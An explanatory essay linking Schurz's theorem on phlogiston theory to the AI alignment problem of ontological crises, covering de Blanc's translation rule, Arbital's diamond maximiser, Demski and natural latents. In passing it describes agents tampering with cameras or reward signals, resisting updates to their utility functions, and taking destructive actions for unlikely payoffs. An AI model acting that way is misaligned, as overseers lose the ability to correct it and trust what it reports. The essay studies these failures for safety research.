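Let A₁ be heating a material in air, and R₁ be the material turning into a calx. Let A₂ be putting the material in hydrochloric acid, and R₂ be the material dissolving and giving off inflammable air. Zinc and iron react in both ways, and quartz in neither. A phlogiston chemist who had seen a new metal turn into a calx could infer that it was rich in phlogiston and predict that it would dissolve in the acid. A modern chemist can make the same prediction by inferring that the metal is electropositive, meaning its atoms readily give up electrons.

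Schurz names four areas in which the theory did well: the burning of organic materials, the calcination of metals, the formation of salts from metals and acids, and the reversal of the last two. The table also includes the inverse process from his work with Votsis.

| Expression in phlogiston theory | Counterpart in modern chemistry |
|---|---|
| rich in phlogiston | electropositive |
| losing phlogiston | giving up electrons to a bonding partner that attracts them more strongly |
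| gaining phlogiston | taking electrons back from the partner as the bond breaks |
| phlogiston | none |

"Phlogiston" has no counterpart because chemists never had a test for phlogiston itself. They tested whether a body was rich in it, losing it or gaining it. Several identified phlogiston with inflammable air, which they could collect, but Schurz and Votsis point out that this identification doesn't hold everywhere the theory worked.

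Schurz explains the difference by distinguishing a concept's outer structure from its inner structure. The outer structure of "losing phlogiston" consists of its connections with what chemists observed and with other concepts that have counterparts, such as its inverse, "gaining phlogiston". Chemists kept this outer structure but gave up the inner structure, which is the claim that the process consists of a special substance leaving the body.

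He thinks the same distinction applies to current physics. Physicists are confident that protons exist, because protons are the common cause of many regularities they can measure. He says they are much less sure that a proton consists of three quarks, because they can't isolate a quark. This exaggerates the doubt about quarks. Physicists have fired electrons at protons and measured how quarks share a proton's momentum, so quarks have an outer structure of their own.

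The distinction also helps with Ladyman's objection that the Ramsey sentence of phlogiston theory is false because it still implies that burning bodies release something. Schurz replaces the whole expression "losing phlogiston" with a variable, instead of only the word "phlogiston". The result is roughly: *There is a process X that a metal undergoes if and only if it turns to calx when heated in air, and that it undergoes if and only if it dissolves when put in acid.* This doesn't imply that anything leaves the metal, so it can be true. But Max Newman's objection then applies, because if any collection of events counts as a process, the sentence is true whenever the observable links hold. The claim becomes informative only when modern chemistry identifies X as giving up electrons.

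Some metals fit the theorem less well. Copper turns into a black calx when heated in air, but it doesn't readily give electrons to hydrogen ions, so it barely reacts with hydrochloric acid and produces no inflammable air. Chemists thought that gold, like all metals, contained phlogiston, but heating it in a furnace doesn't turn it into a calx. The four conditions hold only if we leave such metals out of the domain or choose the tests more carefully. Chemists in the 1770s could have done this themselves, since they had the metals and the acids.

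Whether a goal survives therefore depends heavily on its wording. The agent that wants to fill its warehouse with phlogiston has a goal stated in the one expression with no counterpart in the new theory. If its engineers had written "materials rich in phlogiston", then by the theorem its goal would translate to collecting electropositive materials.

### Why one kind of phenomenon is not enough

The proof requires at least two kinds of circumstance. If T connects φ with only one reaction in one kind of circumstance, there is no link between reactions for T* to recover. T* must still predict that reaction to keep T's success, but it can do so without a counterpart for φ.

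Schurz's example is Aristotle's physics, which gave a separate cause for each kind of motion. A stone falls because it seeks its natural place, a thrown stone keeps going because the air pushes it, and the stars circle because circular motion is natural to their material. Knowing that a stone seeks its natural place doesn't help us predict how it will fly when thrown. Schurz concludes that we can't establish a correspondence between Aristotle's physics and Newton's, although Newton's also had to predict that stones fall.

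The requirement also excludes explanations like "some power wanted this to happen". A god's wish can explain a storm, and another wish can explain a good harvest, but neither wish lets us predict the other event, and we learn of each wish only after its event has happened. Because an event constrains the power behind it so little, people can invent any number of such explanations. Schurz cites the biologist Edward O. Wilson's estimate that humanity has produced about 100,000 religious stories about the origin of the world. Phlogiston was a much better idea because a single property explained what happened in fires, furnaces and acid.

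Schurz's conditions have an advantage over the general no-miracles argument because they specify what sort of success matters. A theory has to use one hidden property to predict how an object will behave in circumstances where nobody has yet tested it. Fitting the evidence is a poor sign of truth on its own, since a made-up story can be designed to fit perfectly.

### Indirect reference

The theorem guarantees a match between φ and φ* only within the domain A. Outside A, the old theory may make false predictions, and the new one corrects them. An agent that pushes its goal to extremes is likely to leave A.

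Schurz says that, inside A, we can reinterpret the old expression as standing for the new process, and every measurement rule for it stays true. He calls this indirect reference. "Losing phlogiston" still never meant "giving up electrons", and he says that the connection between them is a claim about the world that happens to be true in those circumstances. He also doesn't think that two processes happen when zinc dissolves, one involving phlogiston and the other electrons.

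Rivat describes a similar relation between Newton's gravity and Einstein's. Newton's force acts directly between distant bodies, while in Einstein's theory gravitational effects spread from place to place through curved spacetime. The two descriptions are incompatible, but near the Earth both pick out what makes the same bodies fall.

Indirect reference depends only on the measurement rules and the later theory, so it avoids the question that troubled Kitcher's account of Priestley, which was what a chemist had in mind when he used a phrase. For the same reason, it is doubtful whether we should call it reference, because it shows only what we can take the old words to stand for, not what the chemists were talking about. It may still be enough to answer Laudan, whose counterexample argument assumed that a theory is approximately true only if its central terms refer. Schurz can agree that "phlogiston"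 refers to nothing and still say that the theory was partly true, because longer expressions containing the word have counterparts. *The Prospective Stance in Realism* (Votsis 2011) presents Schurz as a dissenter from the majority view that phlogiston and caloric do not refer, but this overstates his disagreement about phlogiston.

### Concepts with two counterparts

Schurz applies the theorem to other cases on Laudan's list. For Fresnel's theory, he matches the vibration speed of the ether's molecules to the strength of the vibrating electromagnetic field.

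Schurz matches the amount of caloric in a body with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. This works for a given body that only gets hotter or colder, but not for melting ice, so in their joint paper Schurz and Votsis match latent caloric with potential energy instead. For Carnot's engines, the counterpart of caloric is entropy. The counterpart therefore depends on which experiments we include in the domain.

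Newton's "mass" is the other main example in *Structural Correspondence, Indirect Reference, and Partial Truth* (Schurz 2009). Hartry Field pointed out that relativity offers two counterparts, rest mass (also called proper mass) and relativistic mass. Schurz says this fits the theorem well, since several counterparts for φ in T* must agree with each other throughout A but may differ elsewhere. For a body moving at 1,000 metres a second, the two masses differ by only about six parts in a trillion, which no one in Newton's time could have noticed.

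The theorem fits this case less well than he suggests. It is about exact equivalence, and even at low speeds the two masses are only approximately equal. Causal normality is also a problem. If a body's relativistic mass is larger than its rest mass, the body is moving, and its speed is one of the circumstances that an experimenter chooses. A purely theoretical description therefore implies something about the circumstances, which the fourth condition forbids.

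The same reasoning applies to any two counterparts that agree everywhere in A but differ outside it. Saying that a thing has one and lacks the other would imply that it is outside A. So if all four conditions hold strictly, nothing can have one counterpart without the other, and the theorem doesn't quite cover cases in which one concept splits into two.

Causal normality may also fail for things that choose their own circumstances. A good theory of a moth's nervous system, for example, might imply that the moth will fly to a lamp. The condition suits laboratory materials such as zinc better, because nothing in the nature of zinc puts it in acid.

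### Does the successor have to be true?

An old expression refers indirectly to something only if its counterpart refers, which requires the new theory to be at least partly true. Doppelt criticized structural realism for this dependence on current science, but Schurz accepts it. He says the theorem alone supports only a "conditional realism", the claim that if our present theories are approximately true, then successful past theories that met the theorem's conditions were partly true as well.

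Lavoisier's chemistry shows why the "if" matters. In 1790 it was the successor to phlogiston theory, and it gave "losing phlogiston" a different counterpart, combining with oxygen. Lavoisier applied this even to metals dissolving in muriatic (hydrochloric) acid. Chang notes that Cavendish objected to Lavoisier's theory of acids in 1784 because muriatic acid stayed acidic even when chemists combined it with phlogiston, which Cavendish considered equivalent to trying to remove its oxygen. Anyone who used the theorem in 1790 would have found a counterpart but been partly wrong about what it was.

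Schurz replies to this kind of case that correspondence is transitive, so it carries over from one theory to the next. "Rich in phlogiston" corresponds to "having a strong affinity for oxygen", which corresponds to "electropositive", so the first corresponds to the last wherever all three theories make the same successful predictions. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence between theories and convergence to truth*, uses this property to define what it means for a series of theories to approach the truth. Transitivity explains how a series of partly mistaken theories can preserve something, but the answer to "what was it all along?" may still change with each new theory.

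To get beyond conditional realism, Schurz adds minimal realism, the assumption that an external reality causes what we observe and that an ideal theory could describe its structure approximately. The ideal theory would have to be causally normal, explain the phenomena through its theoretical part, and use a language that humans could in principle have. Nobody needs to discover it, and it may be too complicated for any human to understand. If such a theory is possible, we can treat it as the final successor to our own theories, and the theorem then implies that every qualifying expression in present science has a counterpart in it. Those expressions are therefore partly true, which gives Schurz a weak form of realism without the no-miracles argument.

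The assumption is less minimal than its name suggests, because it includes the third and fourth conditions of the theorem. A follower of van Fraassen could believe in an external world and still see no reason to grant that an ideal theory would meet those conditions. The conclusion is only that "electropositive" has a counterpart in the ideal theory, not what that counterpart is or how complicated it might be.

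### Can scientists apply it in advance?

Kyle Stanford complained that realists identify the successful parts of a theory only by looking back from its successor. Votsis accepts that realists are partly to blame, because they relied on scientists' opinions about which parts were essential and treated survival as the main route to truth. He argues instead that a part is likely to survive because it is successful, and that we can identify the successful parts by tracing what a confirmed prediction depends on. He looks for the equations behind the prediction and only as much interpretation as is needed to derive it. In his example from quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation predicts that particles can tunnel through barriers, an effect engineers use in flash memory. The prediction doesn't depend on whether there are many worlds, so he expects physicists to be able to drop such interpretations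 without losing any of the success.

Schurz's second condition provides a similar test for theories with no equations. It concerns only the old theory and its experiments, so a chemist in 1780 could have applied it. He would have listed the expressions that predicted reactions in more than one kind of circumstance, and found "losing phlogiston" on the list but not "phlogiston". He could have concluded that any successor that explained the same links would need a counterpart for "losing phlogiston", though he could not have known that the counterpart would involve electrons.

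## What happens to an agent whose goal names something its new model lacks?

Schurz's theorem guarantees counterparts for only some of an old theory's expressions. An agent that changes its world model needs a full translation, because it can't choose between actions until it can score their outcomes. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) named this problem and proposed a solution.

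His example is an agent taught classical physics and given the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all.

The online forum LessWrong also applies the term "ontological crisis" to people. Its *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals based on that faith no longer make sense. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, adds that such a person may keep helping the poor but justify it by a moral theory instead of the Bible. People work this out as they go, but engineers would prefer a rule they can check before they switch the agent on.

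### De Blanc's translation rule

De Blanc uses a very simple kind of world model, the finite state model. It has a fixed number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. Two kinds of matrix (a table of numbers) describe the model completely:

- T*ˣ*, one for each action *x*, gives the probability of each next state, with one column for each present state.
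- A gives the probability of each sensor reading, with one column for each state.

Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one. The utility function U gives a number to every state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that translates states of O₁ into states of O₀, so that the agent can score a new state by translating it and applying U. Mathematicians write this combination as U∘φ. Often no single old state matches a new one, so φ gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old states:

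(U∘φ)(new state) = sum over old states of (probability φ gives the old state) × U(old state).

If φ divides a new state evenly between old states worth 0 and 10, the new state is worth 5.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models are built, whatever labels their states carry. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ should pair each state with its twin, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so. He therefore introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and chooses the two maps together so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. (Despite its name, φ⁻¹ need not reverse φ exactly.) The maps should meet four conditions:

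1. φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ ≈ T₁*ˣ*. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as in the new model.
2. φT₁*ˣ*φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀*ˣ*. The new model should be able to reproduce the old model's predictions in the same way.
3. A₀φ ≈ A₁. A new state and its translation should lead the agent to expect the same sensor readings.
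4. A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀. The same should hold for an old state and its translation.

He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), which shows how badly probabilities Q approximate the true probabilities P. It is zero if they are equal and infinite if Q gives no chance to something that can happen. For a matrix, he adds up the divergences of its columns. The agent then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make this total as small as possible:

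Σ*ₓ* D(T₁*ˣ*‖φ⁻¹T₀*ˣ*φ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σ*ₓ* D(T₀*ˣ*‖φT₁*ˣ*φ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The total adds the errors in predicting the effects of actions to the errors in predicting sensor readings, in both directions. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrices the wrong sizes to multiply, so the version above follows his explanation instead.

### Four squares become five

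De Blanc tested the rule on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for that square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. This can stop at a solution that is better only than its near neighbours, so he ran the program ten times and kept the best result:

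| New square | Translation into the old corridor | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | square 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | square 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | square 2 (50.3%) or square 3 (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | square 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | square 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as we would expect. De Blanc adds that if we translate from one model to the other and back, we nearly recover where we started. This holds for the old squares, the middle two of which return to themselves about 85% of the time. But the new middle square returns to itself only 28% of the time and otherwise nearly always lands on a neighbour, since the four-square model has no equivalent square. This loss does no harm here, because the agent plans its steps with the five-square model and uses the old one only for scoring.

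The method finds the right end easily because the agent has the same sensors in both models. If φ matched the new right end with the old one only with probability *p*, the sensor term would grow by −ln *p*, because the agent always sees "right end" there. That increase is 0.69 if *p* is one half and infinite if *p* is zero. The shared actions also help, since in either model the agent reaches the right end by repeatedly stepping right. These readings and actions play the same role as the shared vocabulary for observations in Schurz's theorem.

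The agent's sensors help less if its goal concerns squares that look alike. Suppose it had wanted to stand on the third square from the left, which in the old corridor was also the second from the right. The same φ gives the new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would now stand on the fourth square from the left. The translation keeps the distance to the nearer wall, although nothing in the old goal favoured one wall over the other.

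De Blanc's rule translates whole states of the world, not words, so it can work even if "phlogiston" has no counterpart in the new model. An agent with the chemistry of 1770 would describe a warehouse full of charcoal as full of phlogiston. If φ matches that description with the modern description of the same warehouse, the agent will go on collecting charcoal. This gives it something definite to do, but it also makes the old theory's mistakes part of the goal. Some pair of maps always has the lowest total, so the rule will produce a translation even between models that have almost nothing in common. Engineers would need to decide how large a total is too large to trust.

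### Is U∘φ the right goal?

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it works only for certain kinds of model and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do if the agent gets new sensors or motors, if the two models divide time into steps of different lengths, or if states vary continuously. The general problem is still open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) leaves to future work environments where the definition of a state may change over time.

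Readers who discussed Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* on LessWrong in May 2011 had more basic doubts. One thought that upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) usually differ. The asymmetry seems reasonable here, because de Blanc always treats the model's own probabilities as the true ones and the translated probabilities as the approximation. But he gives no argument that the maps with the smallest divergence preserve what the agent cares about.

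Colthurst (2013) made that objection with a longer corridor. An agent believes there are ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and wants to get as far along as possible, so U(*x*) = *x*. It then learns there are a hundred, numbered 0 to 99, ten for each old one. If φ rounds every new position down to an old one, U∘φ rises only once every ten positions. Positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer 39 to 30. It stops at 90, nine steps short of the end, because positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9.

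A reply to Colthurst pointed out that de Blanc's φ gives probabilities and need not jump like this. De Blanc's own corridor example supports the reply. If the agent there had wanted to be as far right as possible, with the old squares worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new squares would be worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, which rises at every step. But nothing in the rule ensures that the new utility function will be smooth.

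Colthurst proposes that engineers give the agent preferences about utility functions, for example that they should be smooth, symmetrical and simple. The agent then picks the function that ranks highest by those standards among those in which the new states corresponding to each old state have, on average, the old state's utility. For the corridor of a hundred positions, (*x* − 4.5)/10 meets this condition and rises steadily to the end. The engineers still have to choose the standards. If they made a robot cautious about risking one resource and it later discovered another, Colthurst notes, its old goal would not determine how cautious to be about the new one.

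He also thought an agent would rarely have to construct φ from scratch, since the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Einstein's special relativity, for instance, came with new rules for combining velocities. Chemistry partly supports him, because Cavendish had already worked out how his version of phlogiston theory related to Lavoisier's system. But the evidence that heat can turn into work did not settle whether to translate "caloric" as energy or entropy.

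### The diamond maximiser

An agent may also keep its old ontology when it should give it up. The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the website Arbital, which explained research on making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. The page asks how to build an agent with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It uses diamond because diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

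Suppose that the programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. They model their agent on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its sensor readings and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. The programmers' version, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms. It works as follows:

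1. The agent gives each possible atomic universe a probability and updates it as new sensor readings come in.
2. For each action, it counts the carbon atoms in each universe that would be bonded to four other carbon atoms.
3. It averages these counts, weighting each universe by its probability.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

Now the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. A person who wanted diamonds would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. AIXI-atomic can't do this, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. The simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent concludes that it probably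 lives in such a universe and tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, though nobody knows what it would do to achieve this.

We can get the same behaviour from an agent that understands nuclear physics but whose utility function counts only *basic* carbon, meaning carbon atoms with no parts. Suppose the agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to such carbon existing. In the worlds where it doesn't exist, every action scores zero, so turning a mountain of real graphite into diamond gains the agent nothing. If destroying the mountain would create one extra atom of basic-carbon diamond in the unlikely worlds, that action has an expected score of one millionth, and the agent destroys the mountain. Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about diamonds made of basic carbon.

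This result suggests that an agent may be dangerous even if it rates every *likely* outcome as equally worthless, as the phlogiston collector might. Unless it is completely certain that nothing it does matters, it may go to great lengths for the sake of the unlikely worlds where something does. In a 2011 table that Pärnpuu reproduces, however, the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated the danger of an ontological crisis as low if it scrambled the agent's utility function so badly that its actions could no longer affect the score. He rated the danger highest if the new utility function resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to notice.

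An agent may also have to rebind its goal long before it discovers new physics. In practice it would think about an aeroplane's wings when working on aerodynamics and its atoms when working on chemistry, rather than model the whole aeroplane atom by atom. It might also often find more efficient ways to represent the same things. Each change of representation could break the link between "diamond" in its goal and diamonds in its model. Despite Arbital's claim that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for rebinding, De Blanc's rule surely counts as one, though only for models with a short list of states.

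### Does every agent face a crisis?

AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense. Its programmers gave it a fixed set of hypotheses, with a starting probability (a prior) for each, and defined its utility function over all of them. New evidence only shifts probability among these hypotheses, so the utility function stays well defined. If no hypothesis fits well, the agent either becomes confused or explains the evidence in its original terms, if necessary by supposing that a giant computer produces it. Only agents that replace one model with another can have the crisis.

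An agent can add to its model without losing anything its goal refers to. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that learns from rewards and starts out aware of only some of the states its environment can be in. When it encounters an unfamiliar state, it adds that state to its list and keeps the old ones, so anything it valued before is still in its model. Learning that phlogiston doesn't exist is different, because it removes something from the model.

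These points are correct, but the fixed prior only moves the problem from the agent to its programmers. They wanted diamonds, and AIXI-atomic won't make them, however well defined its utility function is.

A comment on Arbital's page goes further and calls the whole problem an artifact of the toy example. The commenter argues that making diamonds looks so easy that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which won't work for any realistic goal. Arbital's page also concludes that nobody should write a utility function by hand in this way, and the commenter accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem. They disagree about whether ontology is a helpful way to approach it. Ontology seems at least a reasonable approach, because any method of giving an agent goals about the outside world has to connect those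 goals to something in its model.

### Goals about sensor readings

The simplest way to avoid the crisis is to give the agent no goals about the outside world. AIXI tries to maximise the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. The set of numbers it could receive stays the same whatever it comes to believe about atoms, so its goal is always well defined. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI's mathematics from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function.

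De Blanc considered this approach and rejected it, because people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes they want. An agent that cares about the signal may manipulate it. If programmers ask AIXI for pictures of diamonds, it can build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same danger for an AI that plans by predicting what its cameras will record. The AI could tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening.

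Programmers can't easily fix this by looking inside AIXI for its beliefs about diamonds. One of its programs may contain an accurate model of every atom in the room, but AIXI uses only the program's predictions of sensor readings. There is no general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program.

### Judging by the old model

Perhaps the agent could predict outcomes with its best model but evaluate them with its original one. Engineers would let it learn any physics, but require it to describe each predicted outcome in the original model's terms before scoring it. People arguably do something similar when they learn that a friend is made of atoms and still care about the friend.

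But somebody still has to supply the descriptions. If the agent predicts an outcome in terms of electrons, it needs φ to report how much phlogiston the outcome contains. U∘φ is just a way of evaluating new states by the old model, so this proposal restates de Blanc's problem instead of avoiding it.

The old vocabulary may also have no good description of what happens. Suppose an agent wants as much caloric as possible in the condenser of Carnot's ideal engine. If it translates caloric as entropy, all the caloric that leaves the boiler reaches the condenser, but if it translates caloric as energy, only part of it does. Keeping the old model doesn't settle which figure the agent should enter.

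### Searching the new model

Programmers could instead describe what they want and have the agent look for it in whatever model it learns. Bill Hibbard proposed such a scheme in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The programmers can't know the model in advance, but they may know that the world contains certain kinds of object and can write specifications that should match those objects in the model. The agent can repeat the search whenever its model changes.

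Arbital gives an example of such a specification for carbon. The agent would look for things made of six smaller things of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, with each larger thing bound to four others like it in a tetrahedron. The smaller things are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the specification doesn't have to name them. This is very close to David Lewis's descriptive theory of reference. Arbital also suggests that the agent could identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds, which is a causal theory of reference. Both suggestions inherit familiar problems. A description may fit nothing, or too many things, and the camera and the lamp also cause the picture.

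Hibbard saw that the specifications might match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching its environment for a match. Pärnpuu calls such goals warrantless, and compares them to sending a machine to find his sister when he doesn't have one. He thinks researchers have treated several different problems as one. Rebinding may be fairly easy if a law connects the old concept to the new one, as when physicists identify heat with molecular motion. It is harder when one old concept corresponds to many different things, as pain may correspond to different physical states in people and chimpanzees. His correction is useful because the diamond maximiser and the phlogiston collector need different kinds of help. Diamonds still exist after the discovery of protons, so the agent only has to find them, whereas no search will find phlogiston.

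Even a successful search can give the agent a bad incentive. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard points out that a utility function computed from a learned model only approximates what the designers intended, so the agent should recompute it as the model improves. But the agent chooses its actions by its present utility function, and it may have a reason to prevent the update if it calculates that doing so will score better by that function.

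De Blanc's plan for practical use would avoid this. The programmer would define utility on one ontology, and a program would translate it to every other ontology in a specified family before anyone turned the agent on. The agent would then have a single utility function covering all of them, so it would not need to update that function when it switched between them. But the programmer must specify the family in advance, and a chemist in 1770 could hardly have included quantum mechanics.

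### Asking the programmers

If the agent isn't sure how to reinterpret its goal, it could ask. Arbital favors this over letting the agent average over several possible meanings, especially when those meanings call for different plans. Engineers currently avoid the problem in roughly the same way. Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that the problem was not yet a practical one because programmers could adjust their systems by hand.

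One objection is that the agent needs to know who its programmers are. If it defines them as beings made of carbon atoms and then finds only quantum fields, it has the same trouble with "programmer" as it had with "diamond". A good answer, from a comment on the Arbital page, is that the agent must have learned what a programmer is from experience and can use the same method under its new physics. More likely, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to will change along with its other beliefs, as a chemist's beliefs about his colleagues do.

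A more serious difficulty is that the programmers may not understand the question. De Blanc notes that people can assign utilities by hand only if they understand the ontology, and they may not understand one that an agent has learned for itself. According to Arbital, the method could work if programmers can read the changes fast enough, or if most changes leave some levels of the model unchanged. A chemist can tell an agent whether to count carbon-14 as carbon, but an agent with a theory as far beyond ours as electrons were beyond Stahl would first have to teach its programmers the theory.

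### Preferences without complete worlds

The diamond maximiser gets into trouble because its programmers defined diamond in terms of what they took to be the basic ingredients of the universe. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that a rational agent doesn't need a goal of that form. He sets out a view he calls reductive utility, which has three parts:

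1. The things an agent has beliefs about are possible worlds, and each world is a complete physical arrangement of the universe.
2. The agent's preferences are a utility function that gives each world a number.
3. A computer can calculate that number, to any accuracy, from a description of the world.

On this view, an agent that values beauty needs a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. If the universe turns out not to be made of quarks, the function has no input.

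Demski would start from what the agent can think about. He uses a version of decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "there is a diamond in the safe". An event need not say anything about quarks, and there need not be any complete descriptions of the world at all. The utilities only have to fit together. If two events A and B can't both happen, then

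U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the diamond is in the safe with probability 0.3 and on the table with probability 0.1, and that these outcomes are worth 10 and 2 respectively. "The diamond is in the safe or on the table" must then be worth (3 + 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 8. An agent with preferences of this kind can learn about protons without redefining anything. It infers both diamonds and protons from experience, and what it learns about protons adds to what it knows about diamonds.

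Demski also rejects the third part of the reductive view. Suppose that an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. No computer can calculate this utility from a complete record of the agent's days, because however many days pass without a press, the agent might still press the button the next day. But an agent that works with events needs only a probability, which it can update. If it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will first press it on day one, ⅛ on day two, and so on, its expected utility starts at 0, then falls to −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two.

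A later reviewer of the essay agreed that ontology is a real problem for the reductive view but thought Demski had only hinted at a solution. Demski doesn't specify what language the agent's propositions are in, or how the agent should revise their utilities as it learns. The reviewer added that another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changes of ontology while keeping utility functions, though it has restrictions of its own. The button example also leaves out a harder case. If a randomly chosen computer program decides when the agent presses the button, the probability that the agent ever presses it can't be computed.

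The reviewer is right that the hard part is missing, as the example of phlogiston shows. "There is a diamond in the safe" is still a well-defined event after the agent learns about protons. So is "There is phlogiston in the warehouse", but its probability falls to zero or close to it when the agent's new model has no phlogiston. If the probability is zero, Jeffrey's formula can't give the event a utility, because it would have to divide by zero. If the probability is one in a billion, the event keeps its high utility, and the agent has a reason to act on the tiny chance that Stahl was right about phlogiston.

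## Can concepts be translated between trained AI systems?

De Blanc's rule requires a list of the states in each world model, and nobody has one for a modern AI system. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until their outputs fit the training data. A network's concepts, if it has any, are somewhere in its weights, unlabeled. To carry a goal from one network to another, engineers would have to find the first network's concept inside the second.

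### When must a translation exist?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts will carry over into another agent's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains these parts by hidden variables, which statisticians call latent variables or latents, and the two agents' latents may be completely different. Alice's latent Λ (lambda) is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

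1. **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, knowing X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. In a sealed box of air at about 300 K, let X₁ and X₂ be the exact motions of the molecules in two one-millimetre cubes some distance apart. Each cube holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. Estimating the temperature from the average energy of N molecules leaves a fractional uncertainty of √(2/(3N)) from chance variation, which here is about five parts in a billion. Either cube therefore gives the temperature of the whole box to within about two millionths of a degree, so redundancy very nearly holds. Mediation very nearly holds too, because countless collisions have scrambled any other connection between the cubes. The speed of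 a single molecule in the first cube is not a natural latent, since nobody could work it out from the second.

Now suppose that Bob's latent meets only the first condition. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob can always calculate it from his own. For the exact case, the reasoning amounts to this:

1. Fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
2. Alice's latent equals f₁(X₁), and it also equals f₂(X₂).
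3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies.
4. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has only one possible value.

Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent follows from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Bob might use a complete record of X₁ as his latent, which trivially meets the mediation condition, and Alice's latent would then have to follow from X₁. He might equally use X₂, and hers would then have to follow from X₂.

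The result also holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. According to the theorem, someone who knows only the coin's bias can then work out that side with an average uncertainty of at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits.

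Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the two conditions to check whether a concept will carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet. "Rich in phlogiston" mostly meets them if X₁ is the result of heating a material in air and X₂ is the result of putting it in acid. For zinc, iron and quartz, either result shows whether the material is rich in phlogiston, and once we know that, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. Copper, which was also a problem for Schurz's theorem, violates the redundancy condition because its two results disagree.

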